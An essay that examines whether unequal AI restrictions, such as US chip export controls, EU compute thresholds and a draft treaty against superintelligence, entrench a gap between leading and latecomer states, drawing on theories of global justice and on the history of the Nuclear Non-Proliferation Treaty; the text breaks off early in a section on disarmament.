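# Do unequal AI restrictions create a permanent divide between haves and have-nots?

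## What the charge says and the terms it uses

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Since then the European Union has put extra obligations on the developers of very large AI models, and some researchers have drafted a treaty that would stop the training of more capable ones. Supporters of such limits cite military use, misuse by criminals, and the possibility of people losing control of a very capable system.

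Only a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, have companies that can train the most capable models. Those countries are the *leading states* here, and the rest are *latecomer states*. The latecomers include many rich countries as well as most of the Global South, the loose political grouping of developing countries. A restriction is *asymmetric* if it limits or burdens some states more than others, in its text or its effect.

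Critics charge that unequal restrictions on AI will lock in today's ranking of states. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) uses the words "haves" and "have nots" in discussing an American export rule that favoured countries willing to side with Washington against China. Others make the same complaint about safety policy. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, proposals to pause AI or create an international agency for it aim at containment, which would protect large companies in rich countries and hold back new ones elsewhere.

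The charge draws on two older complaints. In nuclear diplomacy, developing countries objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons but required all other members to renounce them. In development economics, Ha-Joon Chang argued that rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to grow, then denied those tools to poorer ones. AI can be both a weapon and a means of getting richer, so critics can use either complaint, and answering one may not answer the other.

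### The charge in five claims

A critic's best case is roughly that the leading states built their AI industries under almost no limits and, now that they are ahead, are writing limits that fall mostly on countries that have barely started. AI is becoming an ordinary input to medicine, farming and government, so a country that cannot build it has to rent it from foreign companies, whose governments can cut off access. The critic would add that the lead grows over time because, as The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* explains, users supply data that improve a model, and each generation of models helps to train the next. A latecomer delayed by a few years may therefore end up much more than a few years behind. The critic would also object that latecomers had little part in deciding on the limits. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) makes that point about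 how countries build, test and govern AI in general.

A recent case supports the worry about renting. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two advanced AI models that universities and companies abroad were already using. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, written for a Pakistani newspaper, Ahmad (2026) concluded that when access can be withdrawn like this, a country only licenses the knowledge it has built into its institutions.

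This argument does not depend on bad motives. Aaronson observes in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that governments can discriminate against foreign competitors in AI without directly intending to.

The charge contains five separate claims:

1. The rule binds latecomers more than leaders.
2. What the rule denies to latecomers matters for their development.
3. The rule, and not poverty or a lack of electricity and skills, keeps the gap open.
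4. The gap will last under the rule.
5. The gain in safety does not justify the gap, or a less unequal rule would give the same gain.

Someone can accept the first two claims and still reject the charge. *Entrenchment* means that a gap lasts because of the rule and would otherwise have narrowed, so it requires both claim 3 and claim 4. If claim 3 is false, the gap may still be a grave injustice, but lifting the rule would not close it.

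Developing countries' lack of resources is an obvious rival explanation for claim 3. South Centre's *The AI Race* (2025), from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, attributes their risk of being marginalised to disparities in infrastructure, resources and technical capacity. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points to public debt, which leaves many governments little money for costly AI programmes. The Cairo Review puts the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about $40 million, and the whole project at over $100 million. A government that cannot afford a training run currently loses little from a rule against it.

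A poor country may lose more later. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a trend in which the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued and prices stayed the same, matching the capability of a $40 million run would cost about half a million dollars four years later. That capability would no longer be the newest, but it may be enough for a hospital or a ministry. So a rule that makes no difference to a poor country in one year could become the main obstacle a few years later.

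Claim 4 assumes that the rule holds. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because smuggling is reportedly widespread. Controls also give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry. Building one is more plausible for China than for a small latecomer, and a control that fails against China could still harm other countries.

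Critics can challenge claim 5 in two ways. The first is to argue that the safety gain is too small. Defenders reply that a lead of a few years gives the leader time to develop AI carefully, and that a closer race would remove that time, an argument The Cairo Review sets out before criticising it. Critics can instead accept the danger and argue that a fairer rule would deal with it equally well, but then they have to propose that rule.

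### What a rule can restrict

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by *training* the model on data. Running the finished model is called *inference*. Both take *compute*, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Rules can apply at five points in this process.

**Chips.** Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of top-end chips working together for weeks or months, according to The Cairo Review. The usual unit of measurement is the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments usually restrict access to chips through *export controls*, national rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or access abroad, or require a licence for it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says governments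 list controlled items by technical specification and can also control unlisted items because of who will use them or for what.

**Chip-making machines.** One Dutch company, ASML, has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. The machines contain American parts, and *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) describes how the United States claims authority over foreign goods that depend on its technology. A country without advanced chips needs these machines to make its own, and otherwise stays dependent on whoever will sell to it.

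**Model weights.** SIPRI describes the weights as essentially the knowledge of the model. They fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model *open-weight*. According to Carvao (2025), in *AI Diffusion Rule Dead*, the American rule of January 2025 required licences for exporting advanced chips and model weights, but it did not cover weights that a developer had made public. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, saw this as an incentive for countries outside the circle of close allies to turn to open models. An open model is also hard to withdraw, since other people already have copies.

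**Remote access.** Most users send requests over the internet to a model in the developer's data centre, through an application programming interface (API), and never hold the model's weights. This is the cheapest way for a latecomer to use advanced AI. It is also the easiest for someone else to cut off, because a company can close an account at once, while a chip is hard to recover after it has crossed a border.

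**The scale of training.** A *training threshold* limits the total number of calculations used to train a model, or imposes duties based on that total. The calculations are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times larger, so finishing it in a week would take about 1,600 of those chips.

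*Beyond Training* (2026) lists two official thresholds with different legal effects. EU law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and adds obligations for its developer. An American order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Neither rule prohibited crossing its threshold. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that even a threshold of this kind becomes a barrier to entry for developers in the Global South and pushes them to rent services from the North, an outcome it calls "enforced technological underdevelopment". This claim is hard to accept without evidence that such developers come near the threshold, since those who train small models have no extra duties under it.

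None of the thresholds listed in *Beyond Training* counts the computing power spent on running models. Yet a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by running many times on the same problem. The paper gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design and only 10²⁴ in another. A latecomer can therefore gain capability without a huge training run, but doing so takes many chips, so a control on chips hurts it more than a limit on training does.

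### Three kinds of inequality

Rules can be unequal in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of inequality may not help with another at all. The important part is the *final rule*, which is what each state may do once every delay has ended.

*An unequal final rule* lets some states have a thing and permanently forbids it to others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the standard example. The American chip export rule of January 2025 came close to being one. As Völkerrechtsblog recounts, eighteen allies could buy chips without a licence, twenty-three countries under arms embargoes faced near-certain refusal, and every other country had a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. A government in this last group could double its cap by aligning its export controls with American ones. Its position depended on its relations with Washington and did not improve with time. The Trump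 administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

*Unequal timing* means that all states end up under the same rule, but some have longer to comply. The treaty that protects the ozone layer, for example, gave developing countries ten extra years to give up the chemicals it controlled.

A rule has *equal words with unequal effect* when it sets the same limit for everyone but the leaders have already passed it. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban all new training above 10²⁴ FLOP in every member state. Between 50 and 100 models were already above that limit in mid-2025. The countries that had trained them would keep them in use, and no other country could train an equal model while the ban lasted.

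Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a count by a research group that tracks the industry, gives an idea of which countries those would have been, though for a line ten times higher. It lists 33 models up to mid-2025. Going by their developers, 26 were American, four Chinese, two French and one Saudi. The compute estimates are rough. Those that Epoch AI inferred from test scores are off by a factor of about two on average, and another 22 models may or may not belong on the list. But small errors would not change the fact that nearly all the models came from the United States and China.

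The inequality is less severe in this case because latecomers could also run the many older models that are open-weight, and because the ban would stop the leaders from moving further ahead, which no export control does. Whether the ban entrenches a gap depends on what would have happened without it. If the leaders would otherwise have moved further ahead, the ban could leave latecomers relatively better off.

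One treaty can also combine different kinds of inequality. The same draft requires approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and it makes those two states the only initial members of its governing council, which can admit others. Until it does, the training limit formally applies to all states equally, but the United States and China hold the authority to apply it.

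### What a grace period changes

A *grace period* is a fixed delay before a state must meet an obligation that others must meet at once. It is one form of *differentiated obligations*, which are treaty duties whose content, timing or funding differs between groups of states. *Benefit sharing* is a separate tool that gives other states access to models, compute or income, either in return for accepting limits or as a matter of fairness.

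A grace period changes only when a rule takes effect. If the final rule is unequal, the delay only postpones the hierarchy. If the same limit applies to everyone, but the leaders have already passed it, a delay could in principle let latecomers catch up first, but only if they can use the time. A country that cannot buy the chips, or lacks the electricity and engineers to run them, gains little from ten years' permission to train large models.

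Delay also carries a risk, which depends on the danger one is worried about. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could be catastrophic. On that view, exempting some states would defeat the purpose of the treaty, so their draft gives every member the same 120 days to register its large groups of chips and move them into monitored sites. Someone more worried about slow, cumulative harms has less reason to refuse a delay.

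### What each kind of evidence can show

Moral argument is relevant to claim 5 and to the meaning of "matter" in claim 2. It can establish what a justification for an unequal rule would have to contain, but not how much safety a given rule provides or whether the rule causes the gap.

Treaty history is the best guide to claim 4 because it is the only source that covers decades. The nuclear record can show how states behave under an unequal final rule, and the ozone record can show what a delay achieved. But neither concerns a technology with as many civilian uses as AI. Scher and colleagues similarly say that their own precedents show that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

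Economic history is relevant to claims 2 and 3. It can show whether today's rich countries used the methods they later restricted. Proving that those methods made them rich is harder, since a country that grew with tariffs might have grown without them.

Measurements of chips, models, electricity and skills are the most direct test of claims 1 and 3, but they describe a single point in time, and AI changes quickly. They also cannot show what would have happened under a different rule. The record of AI restrictions since 2022 helps with this because governments have imposed, loosened and withdrawn rules, which allows before-and-after comparisons. These comparisons are rough because many other things were changing at the same time.

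Official statements show what governments ask for and which burdens they mind most, but they are weak evidence of cause, and the setting matters. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports delegates' warnings that advanced computing could concentrate in rich economies. The delegates were speaking at a conference in Shanghai, and China is the main target of American chip controls.

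Claim 1 can be examined most closely in draft agreements, because they contain the unequal clauses. Drafts can also be used to test the second half of claim 5, since a critic who believes in a fairer rule can try to write one. No government has yet put any of these drafts into force, so how such a rule would perform is unknown. Claim 4 will remain the hardest to settle, because the oldest AI chip controls date from 2022 and four years is too short a time to call any gap permanent.

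## Moral argument: when are unequal rules unjust?

Unequal rules can be just. Trade law gives developing countries easier terms than it gives rich ones, and *Trade and Inequality*, a law review article, argues that rich states owe poor ones this treatment as a matter of justice. Critics of AI restrictions therefore have to explain why rules that favour the states already ahead are unjust. An essay in the Cairo Review offers three explanations, each borrowed from a philosopher writing about the world economy in general. The philosophers' own arguments are narrower than the essay's versions.

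### Fair shares of trade

In *Fairness in Practice* (2012), the philosopher Aaron James argued that trading countries owe each other a fair division of what trade produces. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Countries maintain international trade together, in order to raise their national incomes.
2. They have equal status in that practice and an equal interest in gaining from it, and none has a prior claim to a larger share.
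3. Their gains should therefore be equal, unless poor countries gain more.
4. Withholding advanced chips or models gives latecomers a smaller share.
5. So withholding them is unfair.

The Cairo Review reaches step 4 by analogy with James's argument that developing countries may need to use patented ideas freely to get their fair share of the gains from trade, so identical patent rules for all countries can be unfair. In *Fortune and Fairness in Global Economic Life*, James (2017) raised a related objection to trade rules that threaten to confine poor countries to farming and raw materials. A rule that let a country rent a foreign model but not buy the chips to train its own would be open to the same objection.

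*Autarky as a moral baseline* (Olson, 2020) explains that James lets each country keep what it would have gained without trade. A leading state might therefore claim its AI industry as its own achievement. But much of the American lead is a gain from trade, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

Step 4 has a more serious problem. James adjusts each country's fair share for its "endowments", which include its population, natural resources and level of development. If a country gains little from AI because it lacks electricity, James would not consider that part of the shortfall unfair. He would object only to the part that the trade rule causes, so his argument depends on claim 3, that the rule rather than poverty keeps the gap open.

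In *Egalitarian Trade Justice*, Christensen (2023) thinks James has no good reason to accept inequalities that come from endowments. Christensen also criticizes James's position on compensation. Suppose two rich and two poor countries each gain 3 units from trade. James would apparently require no transfers, although he would let the poor countries keep 4 each if trade preferences produced that result. Christensen argues that each rich country should transfer one unit to the poor countries. If that is right, benefit sharing could be a duty even where the gains from AI were already equal.

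James's principle is about how to divide income and does not measure danger, yet a chip that raises a country's income may also help someone there build a weapon. James allows other values to matter, since he concedes that the global economy might be unjustifiable if governments could not make it both fair and environmentally sound. By the same reasoning, some trade in AI could be too dangerous however fairly countries divided the gains. His argument supports latecomers' claim to a fair share, but it does not establish how much danger would override that claim.

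### Coercion and what would justify it

Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, defines coercion more broadly than most people would. One agent coerces another by restricting the other's freedom in a way that is significant, foreseeable and avoidable, compared with how free the other would have been without the intervention. This need not involve a threat. A system of rules can coerce people too, even if nobody is in charge of it, and then everyone who supports the system shares responsibility. The argument about AI is then:

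1. Those who coerce others owe them a justification that respects everyone's freedom equally.
2. AI restrictions coerce people in latecomer states.
3. So the states that impose the restrictions owe those people such a justification.

Whether step 2 is true depends on what we compare the restriction with. Without American export controls, Nvidia would have sold more chips abroad, so the controls do reduce buyers' freedom. This is even clearer when the US government stops a Taiwanese factory from selling to a third country. But a company that keeps its model weights secret has not taken an option away from anyone, because if it had done nothing, there would have been no model. A critic could still object to the wider system of property and trade rules that leaves a few companies in control.

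The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because coercion in this sense can be just, as when a criminal is sent to prison. Valentini also describes an employer who dismisses half the staff in a downturn because the company would otherwise go bankrupt and everyone would lose their jobs. The employer acts rightly if no other savings are possible. Yet if the dismissed workers have no unemployment insurance and must take any job on any terms, something is still wrong with their society.

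The same could be true of an AI restriction. A leading state may be right to withhold a dangerous model if no milder measure would work, but the international system may still wrong the people who go without it by giving them nothing in return. In that case, showing that the restriction was necessary would not settle whether leading states owe compensation.

Some philosophers reject the idea of economic justice between states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), Thomas Nagel holds that duties of justice arise only among people whom the same state coerces in their own name, and that people have only humanitarian duties to outsiders, such as preventing starvation. On that view, latecomers could ask for emergency help but not for a fair share of AI. Valentini replies that a highway robber does not act in the victim's name either,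 yet still owes the victim a justification. This is a good answer to Nagel's reason for excluding foreigners, but it does not show that foreigners have a claim to equality. Valentini's *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate* (2014) defends a middle position, that justice requires more than aid but less than full global equality.

Latecomers that signed a treaty may still have been coerced, depending on what they would have lost by refusing. Cotton (2014), in a review of *Fairness in Practice*, calls membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) voluntary only in a weak sense, because countries have no attractive alternative to joining. A latecomer that signed an AI treaty to avoid losing its supply of chips would have consented in the same weak sense.

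### AI as a shared resource

The Cairo Review's third argument compares computing power and leading models to energy or water:

1. Countries depend on one another economically.
2. In such an economy, everyone has a claim to a fair share of the resources that economic life requires.
3. AI infrastructure is becoming a resource of this kind.
4. So restrictions that keep it from latecomers are unfair.

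The essay associates this idea with Charles Beitz. But *Political Theory and International Relations* (Beitz 1999) makes separate arguments about natural resources and about interdependence, and the one about natural resources does not fit AI well. Nobody deserves to live above an oil field, and the oil was there before anyone claimed it, so the people who live there have no special right to all the benefit. Beitz distinguishes this natural wealth from the wealth that people create by working together. Chips and models are mostly created wealth, so the argument might cover the minerals in a chip but not its design.

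The argument from interdependence carries over better. Trade and investment produce benefits and burdens that would not exist if every country were self-sufficient. Beitz concludes that the rules for dividing them should satisfy the *difference principle*, which John Rawls proposed for a single society. Under this principle, inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Applied globally, it concerns the worst-off people, not the worst-off governments. Helping a rich latecomer such as Saudi Arabia catch up with the United States would therefore do little to satisfy the principle.

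Brian Barry objected that trade alone does not create a bond of this kind, since prehistoric peoples exchanged pottery and weapons without forming a common enterprise. Today's trade has far more shared rules and institutions, but it is still unclear how extensive these must be to create duties of equality.

Beitz also observes that when breaking off a relationship would harm one country much more than another, the country with less to lose can use the threat of a break as leverage. A government whose health service runs on a rented foreign model is exposed to this leverage, whoever deserves the credit for building the model.

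### Equality in law

Völkerrechtsblog makes a legal argument against the American system of sorting countries for chip exports:

1. Under Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, all states are sovereign equals.
2. The UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development recognises a right to development.
3. Both principles lose their force if one state can ration the computing power that development requires according to its own security preferences.
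4. So access to that computing power should be subject to shared international rules.

Sovereign equality, however, means equal legal standing, not equal technology. Sovereignty also supports the case for restrictions, because it includes a state's right to control what leaves its territory. Völkerrechtsblog accepts that international law limits this right only modestly. World trade rules contain an exception for national security. A WTO panel has ruled that governments are not the sole judges of when the exception applies, but no panel has yet considered AI chip controls. The 1986 declaration is a General Assembly resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty would.

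The legal complaint is stronger when it concerns procedure. A country in a restricted group has no right to an explanation, no appeal, and no international body that will hear its case. The sovereignty defence is also weaker when the United States claims authority over chips made in another country.

Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, argue that a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, creates a duty of international cooperation to narrow the AI divide. They would judge arrangements by who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a say in technical standards, and whether poorer countries build their own capacity. The United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind the country whose export controls matter most.

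Scholars in a movement called Third World Approaches to International Law doubt that international law is a neutral remedy. They see it as one way powerful states keep their position. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) argue in *TWAILing AI Governance* that developing countries had little input into major AI rules such as the EU's AI Act. African governments must now adapt to norms that others wrote, which the two scholars compare to the transplanting of colonial legal codes.

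A rule can be good no matter who drafted it. A ban on AI systems that help to design pathogens would protect people in Nairobi even if officials in Brussels wrote it. But Effoduh and Mudeyi object to who has the authority to make rules, and a grace period cannot meet that objection, because ten extra years to comply with a rule do not give a country any part in making it.

Much of their criticism is of foreign companies, for taking African data with little in return and for the low pay and psychological trauma of content moderators in Kenya. Lifting limits on AI would not address these problems. They favour more restriction on data, and praise a Nigerian regulation that requires companies to store certain data inside the country.

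### Replies from defenders of limits

Latecomers to AI may have the most to lose from dangerous uses of it. A country with few doctors, weak computer security and little money for recovery would suffer badly from an engineered epidemic or an attack on its banks, and would have received little of the profit from AI. It could therefore benefit from a limit it never chose. The argument is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for epidemics, since a country that runs few essential services by computer has fewer targets to attack.

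Still, latecomers can benefit from a limit without having consented to it. Beitz, writing about secession, doubts that people owe a state their continued membership in return for benefits they could not practically avoid. By the same reasoning, latecomers do not have to accept a limit just because it makes them safer. A better justification is that one country's AI could harm others, and no state may seriously endanger its neighbours, whether or not it agreed to a rule against doing so. But this applies at least as strongly to the leading states, which have the most capable systems, so it supports limiting dangerous AI everywhere rather than only in latecomer states.

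An essay in the Cairo Review questions whether governments may weigh justice against security, since claims of justice may be strict requirements. But people also have a claim of justice not to die in a preventable catastrophe, so treating such claims as strict does not favour either side. The essay's warning that governments can use powers created for security for other ends, such as economic pressure, is more convincing. It is a good reason to keep restrictions narrow and to check regularly whether they work.

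Another defence is that the leading states will accept nothing fairer, and that an unequal limit is better than none. This may be a good reason for a latecomer state to sign, but it is a poor defence for the leading states, because their own refusal makes the fairer rule unobtainable. Beitz argues that an obstacle counts against an ideal only if nobody could ever remove it, and a government's unwillingness is not that kind of obstacle. A technical obstacle might be, since equal access may be impossible if nobody can find a way to share a model's useful abilities without its dangerous ones.

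Defenders can also argue that access matters less than critics suppose. Rawls thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, and The Cairo Review accepts that access to AI is valuable mainly to countries that can use it well. If so, claims 2 and 3 are weaker for countries with poor institutions. But by the same reasoning, a restriction does more harm to a well-governed latecomer, which could have used the technology well. Countries also don't fully control their own institutions, since, as Valentini points out, international lending conditions, trade rules and tax competition limit what a government can do at home.

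### The sorting dilemma

A Völkerrechtsblog essay objects to the American controls partly because they sort countries without their consent. It proposes published criteria, a right of review and obligations on both sides. These would be fairer, but the essay concedes that they would still divide countries into those that qualify for access and those that do not. Countries with more technology would also have more influence over which criteria counted as principled.

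The dilemma affects nearly every remedy for unequal rules. A grace period for developing countries requires someone to decide which countries are developing. A poor country may fail a neutral-sounding safety test for data centres because it can't afford guards and secure buildings. Even a single limit for all countries can divide them in practice.

Sorting countries is so hard to avoid that it cannot in itself make a rule unjust. The grounds for sorting matter more. A test of whether a country can keep dangerous models secure is clearly connected to the danger, much more so than a test of whether it is an American ally. It also matters whether a country can meet the test by its own efforts, with help if it is poor, and whether it helped set the test.

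Völkerrechtsblog gives an example of export controls becoming fairer. During the Cold War, a Western bloc called CoCom controlled exports without involving the countries affected. Its 1996 successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included more states, published its control lists and reviewed them regularly. But Wassenaar works by consensus, so the wider membership that made it fairer also gave more governments the power to block decisions. Since 2022, Russia has effectively blocked new controls on emerging technologies.

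### One rule, three verdicts

Suppose a treaty limits advanced AI everywhere but lets the leading states keep using the models they already have. The invented figures below give average incomes ten years later for two groups of equal population. Expected income counts a catastrophe as zero income, which is crude but enough for the comparison.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Leaders' income if none occurs | Latecomers' income if none occurs | Latecomers' expected income |
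|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10% | 200 | 40 | 36.0 |
| Treaty | 1% | 198 | 38 | 37.6 |
| Treaty with transfers | 1% | 194 | 42 | 41.6 |

The treaty makes everyone safer and raises the latecomers' expected income. If no catastrophe occurs, though, it raises the ratio between the two groups' incomes from 5 to about 5.2.

A Rawlsian who applies the difference principle globally, as Beitz does, would prefer the plain treaty to no treaty because it improves the prospects of the worst-off. The wider gap is not a decisive objection, since the principle allows inequality that leaves the least advantaged better off than strict equality would (*Distributive Justice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But the treaty with transfers would help them more, so the plain treaty is unjust if the transfers are feasible.

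Rawls himself did not apply the principle between countries. In *The Law of Peoples* he accepted large gaps in wealth once every society had the means to maintain decent institutions, and he recognized a duty to help societies that lacked those means. He objected to inequality between countries when it prevented them from dealing with each other as equals. His objection to inequality in AI would therefore depend on whether the leading countries' advantage let them dictate terms to the rest.

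A *sufficientarian* thinks that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that gaps above that level do not matter. If 35 is enough, the plain treaty is acceptable. If people need 39, the treaty pushes latecomers below that level in the likely case that no catastrophe occurs, so it would need the transfers. A sufficientarian might demand only access to finished AI services, not a right to train a model.

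Incomes matter much less to a defender of equal status. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which even radical inequalities may be just if they arise within legitimate institutions that respect everyone's equal standing. Latecomers with an income of 38 could have equal standing if they had helped write the treaty and could vote to change it, while an income of 42 would not give them that standing if the extra were a gift the leaders could cancel.

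Suppose the plain treaty also promises latecomers full access to advanced AI after ten years. Under this treaty, unlike under a grace period, the latecomers wait for a benefit and bear the loss if the leaders break the promise.

A global Rawlsian would value the promise of later access by how much it improves the prospects of the worst-off, discounted by the chance that the leaders break it. The promise could make the treaty just only if no feasible alternative, such as immediate transfers, would help the worst-off more. A sufficientarian would consider later access unnecessary if everyone already has enough, and too late for someone who needs a medicine now.

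The promise could change the equal-status defender's verdict the most, because it could make a permanent difference in rights temporary. Latecomers would need a fixed date that they could enforce, and the same rights as the leaders after that date. If the leaders could decide in year ten that a country was not ready, that country would still need their permission.

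## The nuclear record: unequal rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most countries also accepted less than the leaders had in return for promises, but these promises had no deadline. Most members renounced nuclear weapons at once. The five that already had them promised to negotiate on disarmament, and every member was to have access to nuclear power and other peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The treaty took effect in 1970, so there is more than half a century of evidence about how the bargain turned out.

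### How the treaty sorts its members

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members in Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met this definition. China qualified because it first tested in October 1964, although it did not join the treaty until 1992, while India, which first tested in 1974, did not qualify. No other country can now qualify by its own efforts, because the cutoff date has passed.

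| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | May keep and build nuclear weapons, but must not transfer them or help other members of the second group get them | Must not make, acquire or seek help in making them |
| III | No duty to accept inspections | Must accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy | The same right, within the limits of Article II |
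| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same duty |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, called *safeguards*. They exist because peaceful and military uses overlap. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb, so inspectors check that nobody diverts the material.

Article IV recognizes peaceful nuclear energy as an "inalienable right". It also requires members "in a position to do so" to help develop it elsewhere, with consideration for the needs of developing areas, but sets no amount of aid and no schedule. Article VI requires members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, but sets no deadline for completing either.

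This is an unequal final rule, because the difference in rights is permanent unless the five agree to end it. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs approval by a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's board. The other members could not change the 1967 date even if they all agreed. They can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, but leaving does not make them nuclear-weapon states under the treaty.

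One clause, in Article X, gave the states without nuclear weapons leverage. It required a conference after twenty-five years to decide by majority vote whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. These states had nearly all the votes, so they could have renewed the treaty for a limited term and made the next renewal depend on progress in disarmament. Instead, on 11 May 1995, the conference extended it indefinitely, alongside political commitments on disarmament and the Middle East that had no comparable means of enforcement.

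The treaty gives latecomers no grace period beyond some time to conclude their inspection agreements. If any states received a delay, it was the five nuclear-weapon states, which kept their weapons while they negotiated disarmament, with no deadline.

### The complaint

Much of the criticism is older than the treaty. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. India's representative, V. C. Trivedi, replied in a long speech, recorded in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967).

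Trivedi argued that the growth of existing arsenals was itself proliferation and caused the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. British and French delegates had warned in the 1950s that more countries would build the bomb unless the existing powers stopped producing it, and more countries had since built it. Trivedi saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other" in the draft treaty, which gave the existing powers "a licence" to keep producing the bomb.

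In the speech, Trivedi also proposed that all states stop making nuclear weapons, which would freeze the arsenals without abolishing them. Inspections would apply to all states, which Trivedi thought could be done by deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" from the relevant article. The draft treaty had no article on disarmament, and Trivedi suggested one affirming the nuclear powers' "solemn resolve" to disarm. The final treaty's duty to negotiate on disarmament is arguably at least as strong, but India got neither the freeze nor equal inspections.

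Romania, a member of the Soviet alliance, shared the poor countries' complaint. It told the same meeting that a treaty without disarmament would "legalize the division of the world" into nuclear and non-nuclear states.

Critics differed on what would satisfy them. In June 1967 Trivedi, India's delegate, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that "Nobody wants any compensation", because the aim was to stop production everywhere. Brazil seemed readier to bargain. Trivedi (1967) reported in *Non-Aligned Meeting*, a telegram to the Indian government, that the Brazilian delegate said other countries could accept a nuclear-weapon monopoly but expected the nuclear powers to take on obligations in return, such as a halt to the arms race, security guarantees and an assurance about peaceful nuclear energy. So benefit sharing might have answered part of Brazil's complaint but very little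 of India's.

Kumar (2020), in *NPT@50*, used archival documents to argue that India decided not to sign the treaty on grounds of national interest, including keeping open the option of a bomb, and then presented the decision as a matter of principle. One senior negotiator doubted that disarmament measures belonged in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but advised the government to keep arguing that they did, to justify not signing. Haksar (1968), the prime minister's secretary, told the delegation in the final *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* to vote for improvements on disarmament and then explain that they did not go far enough. He added that it was "safe to predict" they would not.

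India's complaint that the inspections were unequal was true, even if its motives were selfish. But the files suggest that a fairer text might not have persuaded India to join, since India also feared China and wanted to keep its nuclear options open. Some of its objections were also weak. India wanted a right to *peaceful nuclear explosions*, meant for engineering work such as excavation, but the same negotiator privately conceded that there was no scientific distinction between these devices and weapons. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion.

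In May 1998 India tested five more devices and openly declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the decision in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He asked why nuclear deterrence should work for the West but not for India. If the weapons made the five recognised nuclear powers safer, he saw no reason why it should be dangerous for India to have them. He also argued that the treaty's 1995 extension had made nuclear arsenals legitimate for ever, leaving India "no option" but to build its own openly.

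Singh noticed a further inequality that the treaty's two categories don't reflect. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe have few or no nuclear weapons of their own, but they have an ally's protection. Most of Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. Countries in the same legal category therefore gave up very different amounts of security.

A critic in Himal, a South Asian magazine, rejected this defence, arguing that India's security had improved over the previous decade and that the tests violated India's own view of nuclear deterrence as "abhorrent". Singh's argument also offers little to most have-nots. India's tests, and Pakistan's two weeks later, moved those two countries out of the group without weapons. The rest gained no new rights and had two more nuclear arsenals to worry about.

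### The promise to disarm

The treaty's members without nuclear weapons still care about Article VI. The *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (April 2026), made on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called nuclear disarmament the group's highest priority.

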